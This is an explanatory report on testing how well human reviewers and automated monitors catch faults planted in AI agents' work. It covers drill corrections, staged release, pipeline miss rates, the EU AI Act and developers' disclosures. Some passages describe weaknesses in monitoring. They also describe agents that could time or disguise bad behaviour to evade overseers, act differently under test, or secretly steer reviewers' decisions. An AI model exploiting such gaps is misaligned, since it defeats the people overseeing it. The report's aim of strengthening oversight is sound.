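Because extended trials are expensive, a developer might instead run cheap drills and correct the scores. It would test the same reviewers on the same kinds of fault, both in a drill and by planting faults in live work, then use the difference to adjust later drill results. Nuclear researchers tried something similar with response times and found that gradual faults needed a larger correction than sudden ones. An AI developer would therefore probably need separate corrections for different kinds of fault, such as destructive commands and subtle errors in code.

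It is also unclear whether to scale the miss rate or the detection rate when using drill results to predict live performance. The Boston radiologists missed 12% of cancers in the laboratory and 30% in the clinic. Suppose a reviewer of AI agents showed the same difference, and a colleague then missed 40% of the faults in the drill. Multiplying the colleague's miss rate by 2.5, as the first reviewer's rose, would give a live miss rate of 100%. Reducing the colleague's detection rate by the same proportion as the first reviewer's fell would give a live miss rate of about 52%.

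| Quantity assumed to change by a constant factor | Colleague's predicted miss rate in live work |
|---|---|
| Miss rate (× 2.5) | 100% |
| Hit rate (× 0.80) | 52% |
| Odds of a miss (× 3.1) | 68% |

All three methods fit the first reviewer perfectly but give very different results for her colleague. The correction is most reliable for people and faults whose drill scores are close to the scores used to measure it.

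The precision of a correction for the difference between drill and live miss rates depends on the number of live events. If reviewers missed 10 of 100 faults in drills and 15 of 50 in live work, the live miss rate is an estimated three times the drill rate, with a 95% range of about 1.5 to 6 times. The correction may also go out of date when the agent improves, because faults become rarer and reviewers trust the agent more.

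### Staged release

A developer can't measure how reviewers perform in live work before deployment. A staged release partly solves this problem. The agent starts with a small group of users, or inside the company, and can take only actions that are easy to undo. The developer runs seeded events from the first day, widens the agent's permissions as the evidence about its reviewers improves, and withdraws those permissions if the miss rate rises.

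The developer could use the sample sizes above to decide when to give the agent more access. Fourteen events without a miss would rule out a miss rate of 20% or more, which may be good enough while every action is reversible. The developer might require 59 such events before giving the agent access to customers' data. These thresholds are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how often the agent makes mistakes and how much harm each could do.

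Seeding should continue at the same rate after full release. If it stops, reviewers will eventually realise that they are no longer being tested, whereas the earlier results came from reviewers who expected tests.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) suggests a possible use for such results in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, but treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards. A safety case that relies on human review would need evidence of what share of problems the reviewers catch, since otherwise it would just assume that the review works.

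### Measuring reviewers and automated monitors together

At large AI companies, people see very little of what agents do. An AI monitor, a model that reads records of the agents' activity, flags anything suspicious, and other software often filters the flags before a person sees them. If only a person can stop the agent, the share of faults that the whole system stops is

share of activity monitored × monitor's hit rate × share of flagged faults that reach a person × reviewer's hit rate

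Suppose a monitor covers 95% of an agent's activity and flags 90% of the faults in that activity. If half of the flagged faults reach a reviewer, and she catches 95% of those, the whole system stops about 41% of faults. A developer that tested only its reviewers would report 95%.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, propose planting flaws throughout agents' activity and measuring the share that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. Apollo has tested two automated monitors, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review, by planting failures in records of real agent work. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers behind such monitors.

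Anthropic relies heavily on filtering to select transcripts for human review. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. If Anthropic picked those 50 at random, a flagged transcript with a real fault would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. Its filters presumably do far better, but Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review.

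Such a small queue also affects how long the test takes. At one seeded event per 1,000 reviewed transcripts, collecting 59 events would take nearly 23 years. But a realistic seeding rate should match the prevalence of faults in the queue that reviewers see, and flagged transcripts should contain many more faults than unflagged ones. One seeded event in 50 transcripts might be quite realistic there, and the test would then take 59 weeks.

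The amount of human review an automated system needs is not closely linked to its quality. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. This may be because one system's errors were easier to predict, so reviewers could concentrate on the cases that needed review. A developer that compared only the systems' accuracy would have expected them to need almost the same amount of review.

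### Objections to seeded events

The faults testers invent may not resemble the ones an agent makes. Airports have this problem with threat image projection, where fictitious weapons tend to appear in bags that are too easy to search. A dangerous command swapped into a permission prompt might stand out because it is unrelated to the agent's previous steps. Testers can reduce the problem by adapting faults from real incidents and placing them where they fit the task.

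Testing overseers with randomly placed faults does not account for an agent that is trying to avoid detection. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could choose plans, explanations or timing that hide bad behaviour. Random faults would then be much easier to catch than real ones. The developer could ask a skilled person, or another AI agent, to design faults that get past a particular team. Even so, the test would give an upper limit on the miss rate only for the kinds of faults that somebody thought to try.

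Another objection is that agents may behave differently when they recognise a test. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish normal models from ones that developers had trained to misbehave. This problem affects seeded events less than tests of the agent itself, because the tester supplies the fault. If the software changes only what the reviewer sees, the agent has nothing to recognise. But to set a realistic prevalence and design the faults, the developer still has to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes and of what kinds. Both estimates would be wrong if the agent behaved unusually well during testing.

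Secret tests can also damage trust between staff and their employer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge people's performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. A reviewer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors may learn to recognise those instead of real faults.

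Employers can tell staff that tests will occur without saying when, as American airports do. The Boston radiologists had agreed to receive test cases and still missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. Knowing about the tests may make reviewers more alert, but if the testing is permanent, this is a benefit and doesn't distort the results. Employers can also use individual results only to plan breaks and training. In Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary study of 12 people, participants later recognised that they had accepted plausible work without checking it properly. Showing reviewers the faults they missed may therefore teach them something, provided they don't expect punishment.

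Frequent tests might also lead a reviewer to dismiss a real emergency as another drill. If the software reveals a test only after she has acted, as airport software does, she doesn't have to guess, because every fault calls for the same response. This works well for refusing a single command, but less well for an alarm that would shut down a whole data centre, where it is expensive to act before learning whether the fault was a test.

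### Legal requirements

According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk AI systems to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and override or reverse what it does. Overseers must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

The article does not set a minimum hit rate or require seeded events. A developer could provide clear displays, a stop button and good instructions without finding out whether people would press the button in time. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for including little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require.

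These requirements are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the Act's sections on high-risk systems, including Article 14. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. An agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, while one that fixes bugs in an ordinary company's software probably would not.

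Standards are similarly general. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats measurement and oversight as continuous activities. Raftari finds the framework's categories useful but says evaluations of highly capable agents need more operational detail.

American law is much more specific in some other fields. Pistillo and colleagues point to airport screening and clinical laboratories. Laboratories must process samples whose results the examiner knows but doesn't disclose, alongside samples from real patients, or face sanctions. Staff may still be able to tell which samples come from the examiner, however, which would make the test closer to an announced exercise.

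### What developers publish

Developers publish more about how quickly they can stop an agent than about how reliably people notice that it needs stopping. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection, including isolated test environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. One of the company's tools can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the 35 seconds are counted from "a decision to intervene", so they exclude the time a person or monitor takes to notice the problem and decide.

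In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that. These times don't show how much of the delay came from investigating, getting approval or carrying out the stop. A 35-second halt could have shortened only the last of these, and a drill that timed only the halt would not have measured the time spent on investigation and approval.

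OpenAI's newer monitoring depends less on a prompt human decision. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that window, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. An inattentive reviewer would therefore lose OpenAI some work, whereas Patriot's automatic mode fired unless somebody intervened. A reviewer could still do harm by clearing flags out of habit, so a test of this system should measure how often reviewers clear flags raised by deliberately planted faults.

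Pistillo and colleagues say that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Anthropic reports that people almost always review activity within a week, and within a few days early in a deployment. That may be soon enough to discover a pattern of bad behaviour, but too late to prevent an individual harmful action.

### The 2026 proposals

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body to develop a reporting standard for AI companies. Companies would report the share of deliberately planted flaws that both monitors and reviewers miss, and how long people take to review and fix flagged problems. Some of the planted flaws would be bad proposals for major decisions, such as whether to release a model, and companies would report how often people overrule those proposals.

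Approving such a proposal differs from approving a command because the reviewer has to judge an argument the agent prepared. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly favouring 86% of the time. This suggests the agents had a strong influence, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option unaided.

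Raftari's proposal puts more emphasis on test conditions. It calls for measuring reviewers' workload along with correct rejections, and timing their responses while several agents run at once. Raftari predicts that teams with stopping rules fixed in advance will contain incidents faster than teams that decide case by case, but has not yet tested this.

These measures would be much better than approval rates and halt times, but companies could still produce flattering scores. Pistillo and colleagues don't specify how rare the seeded flaws should be or how many a test needs. One company might plant a flaw in every tenth item during a single announced afternoon, and another might plant one a week for a year. Both could report that their reviewers caught 95%. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably overstate detection in real work, because people behave differently when they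 suspect a test. Scores would be easier to compare if a reporting standard required companies to disclose how common the flaws were, their number and kinds, the reviewers' workload and false alarm rate, and what the reviewers knew about the test.
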